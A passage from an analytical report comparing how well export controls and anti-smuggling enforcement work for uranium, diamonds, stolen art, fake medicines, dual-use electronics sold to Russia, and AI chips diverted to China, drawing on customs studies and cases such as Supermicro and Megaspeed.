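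Intermediaries have come and gone quickly. India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million of tier 3 electronics a month in 2023 and $137 million in August 2024. In July 2024 the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks that financing such sales could expose them to sanctions. Sales fell to $7 million in September. The timing is consistent with the warning having caused the drop, though Risinger and colleagues think efforts by India and Russia to balance their trade also played a part.

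### The price Russia pays

Estimates of the price premium that Russia pays differ widely. Unlike a cocaine price, each comes from customs records, as value divided by quantity.

*From Sanctions to Price Surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a BOFIT study, compared sanctioned with unsanctioned products, then compared the prices China and Turkey charged Russia with those they charged other customers. Ma (2025) reports the main result in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*: the median price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, against a comparison figure of 9%. Ma describes the 9% as the rise in the price of exports from other countries, while The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026) says it covers similar Chinese goods sold elsewhere, which fits the study's design better. On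 that reading, the price to Russia rose about 72% relative to the price elsewhere (1.87 ÷ 1.09 = 1.72).

Russia spent more on Chinese ball bearings over the same period but received fewer of them. The value of China's bearing exports to Russia rose 76% while the number of bearings fell 13%, so the price per bearing doubled.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and Simola | Turkey's sanctioned goods, Russia against other exports | 25–55% higher |
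| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Priority goods, same product and origin, Russia against other buyers | Up 122% after the invasion |
| Lefebvre | Priority goods, the same method with data to 2024 | Up 40% in 2023 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Chinese priority goods, Russia against China's other customers, 2025 | About 300% higher |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Priority goods from all suppliers, against the world price | Under 50% higher for most of the war |

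The 300% premium, which means that Russia pays China four times what other customers pay, is a poor measure of what the controls cost Russia. The 40–50% premium over the world price is a safer guide. Together, the two figures imply that China's other customers pay well under half the world price. Most likely, they buy simpler products under the same codes, or some "Chinese" sales to Russia are Western chips passing through China. Risinger and Hilgenstock note that Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, before most of the controls, perhaps because it wanted better goods or bought in small amounts. They also warn that the results depend heavily on how researchers treat extreme prices.

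The price premium and the fall in import values together give a rough estimate of the quantity Russia receives. If spending on priority goods has halved and prices are 40% higher, Russia gets about 36% of its pre-war quantity, rather than the 50% it would get without the premium. Changes in the mix of goods could move either figure.

Little of the premium pays for the risk of seizure. In *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, Lefebvre (2026) compared Russia with Ukraine, where the war also disrupted shipping, and found that import prices rose by less than 5% in Ukraine in 2023 but by more than 20% in Russia. Higher transport and insurance costs added only about 3%. Prices rose most for products that Russia used to buy from many countries and now buys from few, which suggests that suppliers are charging more because they have less competition. A Chinese firm selling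 Chinese bearings breaks no Chinese law, so its premium can't be used to estimate the maximum interdiction rate, as a smuggler's can.

### A case in Brooklyn, and the agency behind it

In October 2023 federal agents arrested Nikolay Goltsev, a Russian-Canadian from Montreal, with his wife and a partner who ran two companies in Brooklyn. According to prosecutors, Goltsev took orders from buyers linked to the Russian military and placed them with American manufacturers and distributors, sometimes under false names. The suppliers delivered the parts to Brooklyn, and the two companies then sent them to firms in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates, which passed them on to Russia. In about a year they made hundreds of shipments worth more than $7 million.

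Ukrainian forces found parts of the same make and model as those in the Goltsev case in Russian tanks, helicopters and drones. Goltsev pleaded guilty and was sentenced in January 2025 to 40 months in prison. By then the parts had reached their destination, so the authorities had detected the shipments without intercepting them.

The sums in such cases are tiny compared with the trade. Russia imported more than $22 billion of components critical to its military industry in the first ten months of 2023, according to the KSE study, or about $26 billion at an annual rate. The Brooklyn shipments would be about 0.03% of that. In the first months of the war, American officials reported stopping a couple of hundred shipments to Russia worth less than $100 million. Even if the whole coalition had seized $500 million a year, the interdiction rate would have been under 2%. A fairer calculation would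 leave out goods that Chinese firms can lawfully sell. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that almost half of Russia's imports of battlefield goods in those ten months of 2023 came from companies based in coalition countries. If that share held for all $22 billion of components, the rate would still be under 4%.

Refused licences are an even weaker measure. Exporters know that officials will refuse nearly any request to ship these goods to Russia, so honest firms don't apply, and diverters name a buyer in a country where no licence is needed.

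BIS has roughly 600 staff to police all American exports, and only about a dozen officers abroad to check on buyers. Its budget was about $191 million in the 2024 fiscal year, less than 1% of the value of the critical components that Russia imported in 2023. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024) found that the EU has no unified enforcement body, since each member state enforces the EU's rules itself.

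Governments have therefore relied on blacklists, which cost little to maintain. BIS has added more than 200 companies outside Russia to its Entity List, cutting them off from American exports. The Council of the European Union added 60 entities to its own list in April 2026, some of them in third countries, for helping Russia obtain goods such as microelectronics, machine tools and drone parts. A trader can register a new company in days, so the lists need constant updating. Threats against banks stay effective for longer because a bank can't abandon its name and start again.

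### A. Q. Khan's centrifuge suppliers

Pakistan used ordinary suppliers in much the same way half a century ago. In the early 1970s, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning tubes called centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan with designs and knowledge of who made the parts. His buyers then ordered steel tubes, vacuum equipment and electrical inverters, which control motor speed, from European firms. The firms had many lawful customers for these products, which export lists often did not cover. Britain tightened its controls on inverters only after a sale to Pakistan became a public scandal in 1978.

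Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted the ship *BBC China* to Italy and removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts, and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Intelligence agencies had been following the network, so the seizure did not depend on a customs officer recognising the parts.

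Highly enriched uranium has almost no lawful buyers, but the machines that produce it consist largely of parts that have thousands of lawful buyers. Since uranium is hard to buy on the black market, a state can instead buy the means to make it. This takes years, engineers and money, which small-time uranium thieves and their customers lack.

### Whether the controls failed

The argument that the controls have failed is that the parts still reach Russia. Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western components in new Russian weapons, and diverters rarely lose a shipment. A missile factory also needs few parts. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $10,000 worth of foreign chips at pre-war prices. Quadrupling the price of the chips adds $30,000, or 3%, to the cost of the missile. Similarly, higher smuggling costs barely raise the retail price of cocaine because they are a small share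 of it.

Lefebvre takes the opposite view, that the sanctions were meant to make the trade "harder, slower and more expensive", not to stop it, so circumvention is how they impose their cost. This is partly right, but it can make any result look like a success, because even a part that reaches Russia counts in favour of the controls if it cost more. The argument needs a test of whether the extra cost was large enough to matter. Russian import prices rose by about 20% in 2023. If that rise applied to the $52.9 billion of dual-use imports, Russia overpaid by about $9 billion, roughly a twelfth of its military spending that year, though civilian firms paid much of it.

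There is reasonable but indirect evidence that the parts are worse. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that goods from sanctioning countries cost 78% more than other goods before the war, which suggests that the new suppliers sell lower-quality goods. In surveys by Russian researchers, Russian firms often say that Chinese substitutes are of lower quality. None of these studies measures how late the parts arrive.

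Egorov and colleagues offer the best evidence of damage because they studied Russian firms' output rather than their purchases. Firms that had imported soon-to-be-sanctioned goods before the war lost 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. The value of government contracts they won fell by 31%. Competitors did not make up the loss. Firms that had worked on military contracts also lost revenue, but the data end in 2023 and do not show how many missiles Russia would otherwise have built.

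The controls seem to have reduced what Russia's technology firms could make without denying its weapons factories the chips they needed most. Most of the reduction came from ending the coalition's own direct sales. Preventing diversion has contributed little, except where governments threatened banks, as in India. This matters for any control aimed at a buyer who needs only small quantities, because even if total imports fall by a quarter or a half, enough still arrives for the user whose supplies the government pays to secure first.

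## How the three predictors compare across the goods

Western chips still reach Russia and Central African diamonds still reach foreign dealers, but police know of very few thieves who sold stolen plutonium or a famous painting for anything near its value. The table compares the five goods, with two rows for art because a museum can identify its own works but nobody can identify a vase that looters have just dug up.

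| Good | Dollars per kilogram | Traceability | Legitimate buyers | Price a forbidden or illicit buyer pays | Best measure of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-usable uranium and plutonium | 3.4–36 million, asked in one case | High if the producing country cooperates | States and a few licensed operators | No lawful price to compare | About 10% recovered by weight (range 7–18%) |
| Rough diamonds | 467,000 on average | Low after mixing or cutting | Almost anyone in the trade | The ordinary price, after laundering | No rate; officers stopped a handful of Central African shipments |
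| Museum works | Not meaningful | High | Open market | 7–10% of the lawful price | Owners recovered everything after 45% of 38 heists |
| Unrecorded antiquities | Not meaningful | Almost none | Open market | No estimate | No rate, because nobody lists the losses |
| Falsified medicines | 100–1,000,000 for the genuine product | High where pharmacists scan codes, none online | Millions, for the genuine product | No reliable estimate | Seizures of 1.3% or 9% of two weeks' trade |
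| Dual-use electronics | About 9,000 for a simple chip | Low | Most firms outside restricted destinations | 25–50% above the lawful price | Seizures under 4% |

The figure for electronics assumes a $3 microcontroller that weighs a third of a gram. Powerful processors are worth more per kilogram.

The measures of enforcement differ too much to rank the goods from one to five. The museum figure comes from heists that journalists covered, which probably overrepresent recoveries. The uranium figure depends on which seizures analysts treat as coming from the same source. Estimates of the medicine trade differ sevenfold. Antiquities aside, the figures do support three rough tiers, with museum works at the top, weapon-usable material next, and diamonds, medicines and electronics together at the bottom.

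### Which predictor fits the order

In seven pairs, the two goods fall in different tiers. For each pair, a predictor can favour the better-enforced good, favour the other, or fail to separate them.

| Prediction | Right | Wrong | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement is better when value density is lower | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Enforcement is better when traceability is higher | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Enforcement is better when there are fewer legitimate buyers | 3 | 1 | 3 |

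Value density performs worst of the three predictors. Weapon-usable uranium has the highest asking prices per kilogram, yet authorities seem to recover more of it than of the three goods in the bottom tier. The four pairs that include museum works don't count for or against value density, because a painting has no meaningful price per kilogram.

Traceability does best on this count, but it is right about uranium partly by accident. Police caught many of the known sellers through stings and informers, not by tracing the material. The lack of lawful buyers better explains those arrests, though it can't explain why enforcement is so effective for museum works, since anyone may legally buy a painting.

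Both properties reduce the number of unsuspecting buyers. If N people may lawfully buy that type of good, and a share k of them would recognise this particular item as illegal, a seller has about N(1 − k) unsuspecting buyers. For uranium, N is tiny. For a famous painting, N is large but k is close to 1. For a smuggled diamond, N is large and k is close to 0. This combined measure gets six of the seven pairs right but cannot separate museum works from uranium. However, such a measure is easy to construct once the results are known, and nobody has measured k for any of these goods.

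With so few cases, luck is a serious possibility. A predictor that ordered the five goods at random would put museum works first and weapon-usable material second one time in 20. This report considers eight predictors, counting the three properties and the five rival explanations discussed later. If eight unrelated predictors each ordered the goods at random, the chance that at least one would put those two goods first and second is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

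### Pairs that separate the predictors

Rough diamonds and weapon-usable uranium are both so valuable that transport adds almost nothing to their cost, but far more people may buy the diamonds. In 2018 smugglers took perhaps 64 kg of diamonds out of the Central African Republic. At that rate, they would take out more in three years than the 180 kg that Stanev and Fetter give as their best guess for all the weapon-usable material at large in the world. Scarcity doesn't explain the difference, because the United States alone made or acquired 111,700 kg of plutonium, about five times the weight of the rough diamonds that India imported in 2025.

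Comparing plutonium with diamonds is still not a clean test of the number of buyers, because governments guard plutonium while miners dig diamonds out of open riverbeds. Centrifuge parts and uranium are a better pair, since governments fear both for the same reason. A. Q. Khan's buyers got centrifuge parts from ordinary firms, but this comparison is also flawed because Khan had a government behind him and most of the uranium thieves did not.

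A vase in a museum and one from an unrecorded tomb can have the same age, weight and market price, so they differ mainly in traceability. Thieves hide museum pieces for decades or sell them for a tenth of their value, while importers often declare antiquities openly to American customs. This is good evidence that traceability makes stolen goods harder to sell, but weaker evidence about theft itself, because guards and police rarely responded during the museum heists. The law also treats the two vases differently, since a country claiming a looted one usually has to prove where it came from.

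Diamonds and electronics both have many lawful buyers and low traceability, but the average rough diamond is worth about 50 times as much per kilogram as the microcontroller. If value density were decisive, officers would stop a much larger share of the electronics. They appear to stop only a small share of both, as expected from the number of lawful buyers.

### Studies of thousands of products

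Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, ran a larger test using the same kind of gap between trading partners' customs records as the study of antiquities. For 1,663 products that Hong Kong sold to China in 1998, they compared the ratio of Hong Kong's recorded exports to China's recorded imports with China's import tariff plus its value-added tax. Each extra percentage point of tax went with a ratio about 3% higher, so a product taxed 10 points more heavily would have a ratio about a third higher.

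Furniture is the clearest example. In 1996 Chinese tax rates on closely related kinds of furniture differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap was 64% higher for the kinds with the highest rate than for those with the lowest. In 1997 the government made the rates uniform, and the difference in the gaps shrank to about 3%, even though the furniture weighed the same in both years.

Traders evaded the tax mostly by misreporting what they were importing. After accounting for the tax on similar products, Fisman and Wei found strong evidence that importers had declared highly taxed products as lightly taxed ones, some evidence that they had understated prices, and none that they had hidden the total quantity. Value density makes a good easier to hide, but it does little to help a trader who declares the good to customs as something else.

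Whether an officer can tell that the declaration is false matters more for that kind of fraud. Nitsch (2010), in *Trade Mispricing and Illicit Flows*, describes a 2008 study by the economists Beata Javorcik and Gaia Narciso of German exports to ten Eastern European countries. The gap responded more strongly to tariffs for differentiated products, whose quality and therefore price are hard to judge, than for standard goods. In a later study of countries that had joined the World Trade Organization, Javorcik and Narciso found that higher tariffs went with more under-reporting of quantities after the countries joined, and there were signs that mislabelling had become more common.

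Jean, Mitaritonna and Vatan (2018), in *Institutions and Customs Duty Evasion*, found that whether a product is differentiated affects duty evasion only where customs officers do not collude with importers. An officer who has taken a bribe will accept a false declaration for a standard product too.

The widest of these studies, *Tariff Evasion, the Trade Gap, and Structural Trade* (Davies and Studnicka, 2022), used 41.8 million records of trade between 164 exporting and 172 importing countries from 2002 to 2019. A 1% increase in the tariff reduced recorded imports by about 0.02% relative to recorded exports, so doubling a tariff would reduce them by only about 1%. Tariffs, country characteristics and the other variables together explained about 5% of the variation in the gap between recorded exports and recorded imports. Davies and Studnicka attribute much of the rest to noise such as clerical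 errors.

Neither Fisman and Wei nor Davies and Studnicka tested value per kilogram. In Davies and Studnicka's model, an importer smuggles a share s of the goods and pays v for each dollar of smuggled goods, where v includes the dollar itself. The importer increases s until

v + s × (the rise in v per unit of s) = 1 + tariff

The left side is the cost of smuggling slightly more, and the right side is the cost of importing it lawfully. Because v is proportional to the value of the goods, the model does not include a cost per kilogram. The statistical method also removes the effect of any product trait that stays constant over time, which would include most differences in weight.

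Davies and Studnicka's results by sector offer an indirect check on whether value density makes evasion easier. They describe the tariff effect as broadly similar across sectors, but it has the expected sign and is statistically significant in only four of eleven: agriculture, minerals, wood and machinery. It is strongest for minerals, which are among the cheapest goods per kilogram, and not significant for optical and other precision instruments, which are light and expensive. If value density made evasion easier, the effect should tend to be stronger for instruments than for minerals.

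Cheap, heavy goods also get past outright bans. After several Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, Russia banned various foods from their countries. Lukaszuk estimates in *You can smuggle but you can't hide* that smuggling during that dispute was worth roughly $482 million, or 8.56% of the trade that the sanctions stopped, and that most of the evasion probably involved goods that Russia had banned.

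Gaps in trade statistics are poor evidence of how much smuggling there is. Nitsch found the largest mismatches in crude oil, aircraft, ships and gold. Tankers often change destination at sea, and an aircraft exported in December may be counted as an import the following year. Shipping and insurance costs account for most of the roughly 10% difference between Australian and European Union figures for their trade with each other. The gaps are more useful for comparing products or countries, because many of these errors are unrelated to tariffs or corruption.

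### The price premium

The price premium has better evidence than any of the three original predictors, at least when each good is considered separately. Changes in China's furniture taxes and India's gold duty altered the reward for evasion but not the goods themselves, and in both cases evasion moved in the same direction as the reward. Fisman and Wei found that evasion hardly responded to the tax rate when it was low, but rose sharply once the rate passed about 34%. They suggest that a fixed cost, such as a penalty that doesn't depend on the amount evaded, could explain this. Indian gold smuggling may have a similar threshold.

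The premium is harder to use for comparing different goods, because enforcement helps to set it. A stolen Renoir sells cheaply because the buyer may lose it, while Russia pays more for chips because of the controls. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, sorted Russian customs records by trademark and found that goods with Western trademarks rose in price by about 25% more than similar goods with trademarks from neutral countries. A premium of 25% covers seizure losses until a fifth of shipments are seized. Officers seized less than 4%, so smugglers had plenty of room for other costs and profit.

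### Concentration of makers and state backing

A control is easier to enforce when a few firms make the good and all of them are willing to refuse the buyer. Concentration of producers fits the record on sanctioned electronics better than value density does, since Russia found it easier to replace machine tools, which weigh tonnes, than integrated circuits. It also fits uranium, which only a few governments and companies can enrich. It does little to explain stolen art, and anyone with a pill press can make fake medicine.

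Chupilkin and colleagues show that makers' decisions matter. Russian imports fell further for trademarks whose owners had announced they were leaving the Russian market than for those whose owners stayed. Prices also rose more for the departing brands, and traders in neutral countries handled a larger share of their remaining imports.

Those traders offset only about a fifth of the fall in direct sales of industrial and dual-use goods with Western trademarks. Russian buyers offset another 23–40% by switching to neutral trademarks. If these figures are right, substitutes undermined the sanctions at least as much as diversion did. Egorov and colleagues instead attributed almost all the growth in imports from friendly countries to rerouting. They classified goods by where they were made, while Chupilkin and colleagues used the nationality of the trademark's owner, so the two studies count some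 goods differently. Both teams still found that Russia replaced only about half of what it lost.

When a government backs the buyer, the seller doesn't have to approach strangers and the buyer can keep paying after a seizure, which removes two of a smuggler's main problems. State backing may be the most important difference between failed and successful thefts of uranium. The main example is the probable but unproven transfer from Apollo, Pennsylvania, to Israel, and no other known case is comparable. Russia's missile factories are a better-documented example of state-backed buyers, and their government pays whatever the parts cost.

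### Corruption and enforcement budgets

Official corruption has the most consistent support in the trade studies. Berger and Nitsch (2008), in *Gotcha! A Profile of Smuggling in International Trade*, compared exports and imports for the five largest importing countries from 2002 to 2006, across more than 1,200 product categories. The gaps between the two were highly correlated with corruption in both partner countries. Nitsch adds that the exporting country's corruption matters most, and that countries that under-report exports to one large importer tend to under-report them to the others, with a correlation of about 0.9. Kellenberg and Levinson (2016), in *Misreporting Trade*, found that the gaps varied with corruption and with accounting and auditing standards.

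Davies and Studnicka measured the importing country's rule of law on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that a 0.1 increase raised recorded imports by 0.19% relative to exports, but their coefficient of 0.189 implies about 1.9%. The effect was a little over half as large for dual-use goods, perhaps because most governments already watch those goods closely. Tariffs reduced recorded imports of dual-use goods about as much as those of other goods.

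Corruption varies more between countries than between goods, so it cannot easily explain why enforcement is better for uranium than for diamonds. It does help explain why the same good is harder to control in some countries than in others. For example, the traceability of diamonds hardly matters when officials in the Central African Republic let elites carry them through Bangui airport without checks.

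Spending is also hard to separate from the other predictors. The US Department of Energy was spending about $1.8 billion a year on nuclear security when Bunn wrote, more than nine times the 2024 budget of BIS, which polices all American exports of dual-use goods. Governments spend more to control goods they fear and also limit who may own them, so uranium's better record could come from the spending, the small number of buyers, or both.

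More checks don't necessarily reduce evasion. Nitsch describes a 2008 study by Yang of customs enforcement in the Philippines. The authorities lowered the value above which officials inspected shipments from certain countries before departure. This reduced the form of duty avoidance they were targeting, but many importers began routing their goods through export processing zones, where they owed no duty.

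## AI chips: diversion, detection and tracking

An Nvidia H100 card weighs about 1.2 kg and sells lawfully for about $25,000, or roughly $21,000 per kilogram. That is slightly more than wholesale cocaine in Antwerp. Data centres seldom buy single cards, though. Manufacturers usually mount the chips eight to a server, and most of a server's weight is metal, fans and power supplies.

| Unit | Approximate price | Approximate weight | Dollars per kilogram | Power draw |
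|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 card | $25,000 | 1.2 kg | 21,000 | 0.35 kW |
| Server with eight H100s | $250,000 | 130 kg | 1,900 | 10 kW |
| Rack with 72 newer Blackwell chips | $3.5 million | 1,360 kg | 2,600 | 120 kW |

The chip and server prices come from alleged smuggling cases in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. One case involved about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million at the lawful price, or $25,000 each. The largest case works out at about $31,000 per chip, or $250,000 for eight chips. The rack price is a rougher market estimate.

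An AI server is worth about as much per kilogram as American cannabis, well below the $10,000 per kilogram above which transport costs hardly matter. The largest alleged diversion scheme, involving staff of the server maker Supermicro, covered about 80,000 chips. In eight-chip servers, those would weigh about 1,300 tonnes and fill a dozen jumbo freighters, too much to hide the way smugglers hide diamonds.

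A training cluster of 20,000 H100s would need 2,500 servers, weigh 325 tonnes excluding cooling equipment, and draw about 25 megawatts. Smaller lots still have buyers, because one server can run a capable model for a small company. A Chinese vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

### How many losses a smuggler can afford

Epoch AI reports that controlled chips resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times their lawful price, a premium of 50–100%. If risk pay is 5% of the chips' value and transport is free, smuggling at a 50% premium breaks even when officers seize 30% of shipments (1 − 1.05 ÷ 1.5 = 0.30). At a 100% premium, it breaks even when they seize 47.5%.

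Transport at $100 per kilogram would add about 5% of a server's value and lower these limits to about 27% and 45%.

Deals on Epoch AI's list suggest that the premium varies. One trader sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million when their lawful price was about $50 million, a premium of 106%. Another sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a premium of 28%. At that premium, smuggling breaks even with losses of about 18%. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. The premium was probably higher for the newest chips than for the older ones that small Chinese clouds were renting out.

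Officers almost certainly stop less than 30% of the AI chips that smugglers send to China. Epoch AI estimates that about 280,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2025. To stop 30%, officers would have had to seize another 120,000, worth almost $4 billion. No seizures on that scale are on the public record.

Sellers in China also take little risk, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. A vendor in Shenzhen can advertise, whereas a thief with stolen uranium risks arrest each time he approaches a stranger. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found 70 to 100 such chip sellers in 2024.

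In mid-2025 the Financial Times found that the most sought-after and most widely available smuggled chip was the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, but a server holding eight B200s weighs only slightly more than one holding eight H100s. Smugglers who pay for shipping by the kilogram or the crate therefore have reason to prefer the B200. But demand could explain the preference equally well, since Chinese firms could not lawfully buy anything close to a B200.

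### Two estimates of the chips that got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000.

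One of the study's two methods starts from those allegations, which come from indictments and investigative journalism. It lowers the alleged amounts to account for false or exaggerated claims, then divides the result by the share of diversion that becomes public. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the total. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the value alleged in the Supermicro case, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

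A rough version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others, which comes to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of that total is accurate, about 150,000 remain. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 600,000, close to the 530,000 that Epoch AI's full simulation produces for this method.

The detection rate matters most, and nobody has measured it. The study's main text gives a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10–80%, while a footnote gives 24.5% and 10–60%. In the rough calculation, a rate of 10% implies 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 60% implies 255,000 and 80% implies 190,000, so the discrepancy affects only the low end of the range of chip totals.

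Detection is much easier than interdiction. If prosecutors uncover a scheme that has already delivered 10,000 chips, all 10,000 count as detected and none as interdicted, so a trade could have a detection rate of 25% and an interdiction rate near zero. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), not on drug smuggling. Chip diversion resembles fraud because it leaves invoices and customs declarations and involves employees who can talk, and catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier sales. An interdiction rate can't be calculated from the study's database, which excludes attempts known to have failed.

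The other method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells per year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, which gives about 118,000 chips. The study also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. For all years to the end of 2025, this method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents.

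Epoch AI averages the two methods, giving more weight to the allegations. The combined median is still closer to the higher estimate, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them pulls the median up.

The resale method follows an earlier model in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected the CNAS figure to 2025.

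| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

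Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is 24% higher than the CNAS estimate in number of chips and 54% higher in computing capacity. The gap in computing capacity is larger because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and fewer were older A100s. All three estimates use some of the CNAS assumptions and much of the same journalism, so their similarity is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

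CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied about 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may be offering the same chips.

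### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer". Prosecutors say that the scheme began around October 2023, and that the servers went to an intermediary, "Company-1" in the indictment, before brokers sent most of them on to China.

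The indictment alleges that goods worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and that Company-1 could not store or use what it was ordering. The 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would draw more than 100 megawatts, so anyone who compared the orders with the buyer's electricity supply would have had reason to doubt them. BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 well before the charges became public, but most of the chips had allegedly left by then.

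Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has ended its relationship with all three.

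In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people accused of helping to forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China. The nine reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). In a separate case, US federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

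The allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, come from journalists. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is the second-largest item on Epoch AI's list, but it does not show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a site Nvidia had not counted.

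The case has since become political. House Democrats want the records of a chip diversion investigation in Singapore, and lawmakers are examining whether American officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that members of Congress are also questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls and his 11-day resignation in November.

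### Large buyers, small clouds and dummy servers

A few American technology companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, and their use of them is easy to check. Hundreds of smaller cloud providers, resellers, universities and firms may also lawfully own the chips. CNAS expects diversion to come from this second group, either through shell companies that buy modest numbers from resellers or through smugglers who set up a working cloud company abroad, order in bulk from server makers and divert part of each order.

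Most of the alleged volume came from bulk orders. Two of the twelve diversion cases on Epoch AI's list, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 chips. The other ten total fewer than 30,000, and one of them involved six. If the list is representative, thoroughly checking a few dozen large foreign buyers would catch more diverted chips than policing every reseller. But large schemes are also more likely to attract prosecutors and journalists, so small ones are probably undercounted.

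Sellers are supposed to vet their customers by checking who owns the company, what it does and whether it has a data centre that could use the order. This works only if the seller wants to know the answer, and prosecutors allege that insiders at Supermicro arranged the diversion themselves. Even an honest seller may visit a customer for reasons other than checking for diversion. One $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure that the expensive equipment was properly installed, according to a report quoted by Epoch AI.

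Government inspections can fail too. According to the indictment, the real servers were already in China when Sun helped set out "dummy" servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to see the stored equipment. Stored servers are switched off, so an inspector who counts cases and reads labels learns little about what the cases contain.

An inspector could instead pick servers at random, switch them on and ask the chips for their identity. If a share d of the servers are fake, checking n of them exposes the fraud with probability

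1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If half the units at a site are fake, five random checks would find at least one fake 97% of the time. If 5% are fake, an inspector needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. BIS is short of officers abroad, but a few checks per site would be enough where nearly everything is missing.

In the November blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill before Congress provides only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, whereas nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice.

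Insiders may be a better source of evidence on chip diversion than inspections. Large-scale diversion needs salespeople, accountants and freight agents, any of whom could report it. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC's programme has brought in $7–22 billion in penalties since 2011. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS spends about $55 million a year on enforcement.

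### What American rules allow in December 2026

Who may lawfully buy a chip depends on its performance, its destination and the nationality of the buyer's parent company. The main measure of performance is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and a B200 about 36,000.

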